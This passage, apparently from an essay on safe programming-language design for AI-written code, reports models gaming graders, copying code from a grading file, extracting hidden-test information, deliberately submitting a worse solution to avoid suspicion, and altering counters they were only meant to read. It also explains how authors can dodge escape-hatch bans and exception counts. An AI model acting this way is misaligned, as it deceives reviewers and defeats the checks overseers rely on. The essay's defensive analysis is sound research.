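The late version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before the extra training, so the documents about finishing the task changed little, while those about honesty made a large difference. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an example, the model called its plan "explicit deception" and went ahead. These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the percentages don't describe any product. But the experiment does show that a restriction is weak when it exists only as an instruction, since the model could break its promise because the tool was still available.

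Training a model to cheat on tests seems to strengthen the tendency. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average difference in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points, and it rose to 86 in a version trained to cheat. The increase was much smaller for another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

Højmark and colleagues also collect cases in which coding models tried to pass tests instead of doing the task. During the o3 run, a model found a grading file that checked for specific text-processing code, and added that code to a program that didn't need it. When the evaluation organisation METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

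Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos once obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An author that starts by chasing a score can end up deceiving the reviewer, so a language designer would be unwise to assume that only malicious authors hide things.

If training rewards programs that compile, a restricted language's compiler becomes part of the grader, and the model learns whatever gets past it. This is harmless when following a rule literally achieves its purpose, but otherwise training could teach the model to declare enormous maximums or write empty specifications.

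### Underhanded code contests

Some of the best evidence about skilled deceivers comes from underhanded code contests, in which programmers try to write code that looks innocent but contains a hidden flaw. The Underhanded C Contest lists seven contests between 2005 and 2014. *On the underhanded crypto contest* (Caudill, 2015) describes organising one for encryption. *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest* (Heintel, 2020) reports 16 qualifying entries in that year's contest for Solidity.

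The contests show such code is possible, but they don't measure how often it would get past a reviewer. Contest judges know that every entry is supposed to contain a flaw, while an ordinary reviewer usually expects an honest author and may be short of time. Under the Solidity contest's 2024 rules, entrants were to explain the flaw in a separate file, so that judges could read the code without knowing where to look.

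The judges' standards suggest which constructs deceivers prefer. In the rules for the 2022 contest, Solidity (2022) warned entrants that inline assembly without a clear reason would immediately look suspicious, however clever the flaw inside it. Two years later, the judge Patrick Collins said that bizarre design choices are usually the first clue to a hidden bug. A ban on assembly may therefore do less against a skilled deceiver than it seems to, because reviewers already treat assembly with suspicion. Modifiers and overloaded functions are better places to hide a flaw because they look ordinary. Vyper's notational restrictions prevented none of the faults in the list of 19, but they may be more useful against a malicious author than a careless one.

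The 2024 contest came closest to testing a restricted feature. Entrants had to use transient storage, which keeps a contract's data only until the end of a transaction. Solidity programmers could then reach it only through assembly. The contest received eight entries, four of them valid (Mehta, 2024, *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2024*). Very few had a flaw that depended on transient storage, and the judges awarded only one prize. The winning entry, a contract for several blockchains, used ordinary storage on those that lacked transient storage, which created a simple but plausible bug.

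The judges drew different conclusions from the weak entries. One thought that allowing access only through low-level code seemed to leave less room for tampering. Another thought that having to write assembly had been a barrier for contestants, and a third asked whether the feature was safe or developers had held back. The contest can't settle this, because it had only eight entries and its first prize was a conference ticket, which gave contestants far less reason to persist than a thief who hopes to empty an exchange. It would be more informative to set the same task in Vyper and Solidity and count how many of the flaws reviewers found in each.

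### Rules for escape hatches

A language for AI models could disable escape hatches unless a project's owner asks for them. Vyper lets every author use most of its escape hatches and relies on reviewers to search for their names. Disabling them would stop careless authors, but score-seeking authors would look for workarounds. An author who can't use `unsafe_sub` can get the same wrapped result from a few lines of ordinary arithmetic, which a search for `unsafe_` won't find. If people often have a good reason to use an escape hatch, it is safer to provide one with an obvious name than to make authors build their own.

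The compiler could also count every exception and show the total to the reviewer, for example "this change adds two unchecked subtractions". The reviewer wouldn't have to search for the exceptions, but would still have to work out which ones are dangerous. Auditors studied the unchecked formula in Yearn's pool and still missed the flaw.

The number of exceptions would also be a poor target for training. If a model loses points for each exception, it can put one `unsafe_sub` in a function called `subtract` and call that function forty times, so that the report lists one exception instead of forty. A better report would also list every place that reaches an exception indirectly, although in a large program that list could be too long for anyone to read.

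Authors should not be able to change the compiler settings. An author who can edit a Vyper file, for example, can delete the line that turns on its file-wide reentrancy lock. A company could keep the settings, the compiler version and the tests somewhere the model can't write to, and compile the finished program on a separate machine. This matters even when nobody intends to cheat. In the Vulcan experiments, model-written cache policies altered counters they were only supposed to read.

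But an author who can't change the checks may still be able to read them. The model that copied a pattern from the grading file didn't have to edit it. Hiding some of the tests helps, though a model may try to find out what they contain, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the language's rules makes little sense, because an honest author needs to know them.

### An accepted way to fail

Some tasks can't be done within the rules. A task might require a program to process a list with no known maximum length in a single run, or to fetch data from a website it has no permission to reach. If only a finished program is rewarded, the model has a strong reason to look for a workaround. It needs another acceptable result, such as a short report in which it identifies the rule that blocks the task and asks a person to decide whether to change the rule or the task.

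An honest report that the rules block a task has to earn more than a workaround does on average. Suppose a program that passes earns one point and a caught workaround earns nothing. If the checks catch 30% of workarounds, a workaround earns 0.7 points on average, so a report would have to earn more than that. If they catch 95%, a workaround averages 0.05 points, and a report worth 0.1 is enough. The lower reward is preferable because a higher one would encourage a model to blame the rules whenever a task was merely difficult. Giving a sample of the same tasks to another model could test for false reports. A restricted language helps by making some workarounds impossible and others easier to catch.

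Microsoft has proposed a similar general rule for its own models. In September 2026 it published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

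The draft had not yet shaped any model when Microsoft published it. Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, reports that Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation and planned to use a revised version in developing its models from 2027. The company also plans to use monitoring and other technical controls. This seems wise, because a rule about honest failure is subject to the same score-seeking it is meant to prevent. If a grader rewards models for admitting failure, a score-seeking model will admit failure when it predicts that the grader will check. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model has learned about which behaviour earns a reward.

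The ban on hidden reasoning would help reviewers notice this only when the model writes down its reasons. Anthropic sampled task attempts from the training of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of them, it found internal signs that the model was taking a grader into account, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.
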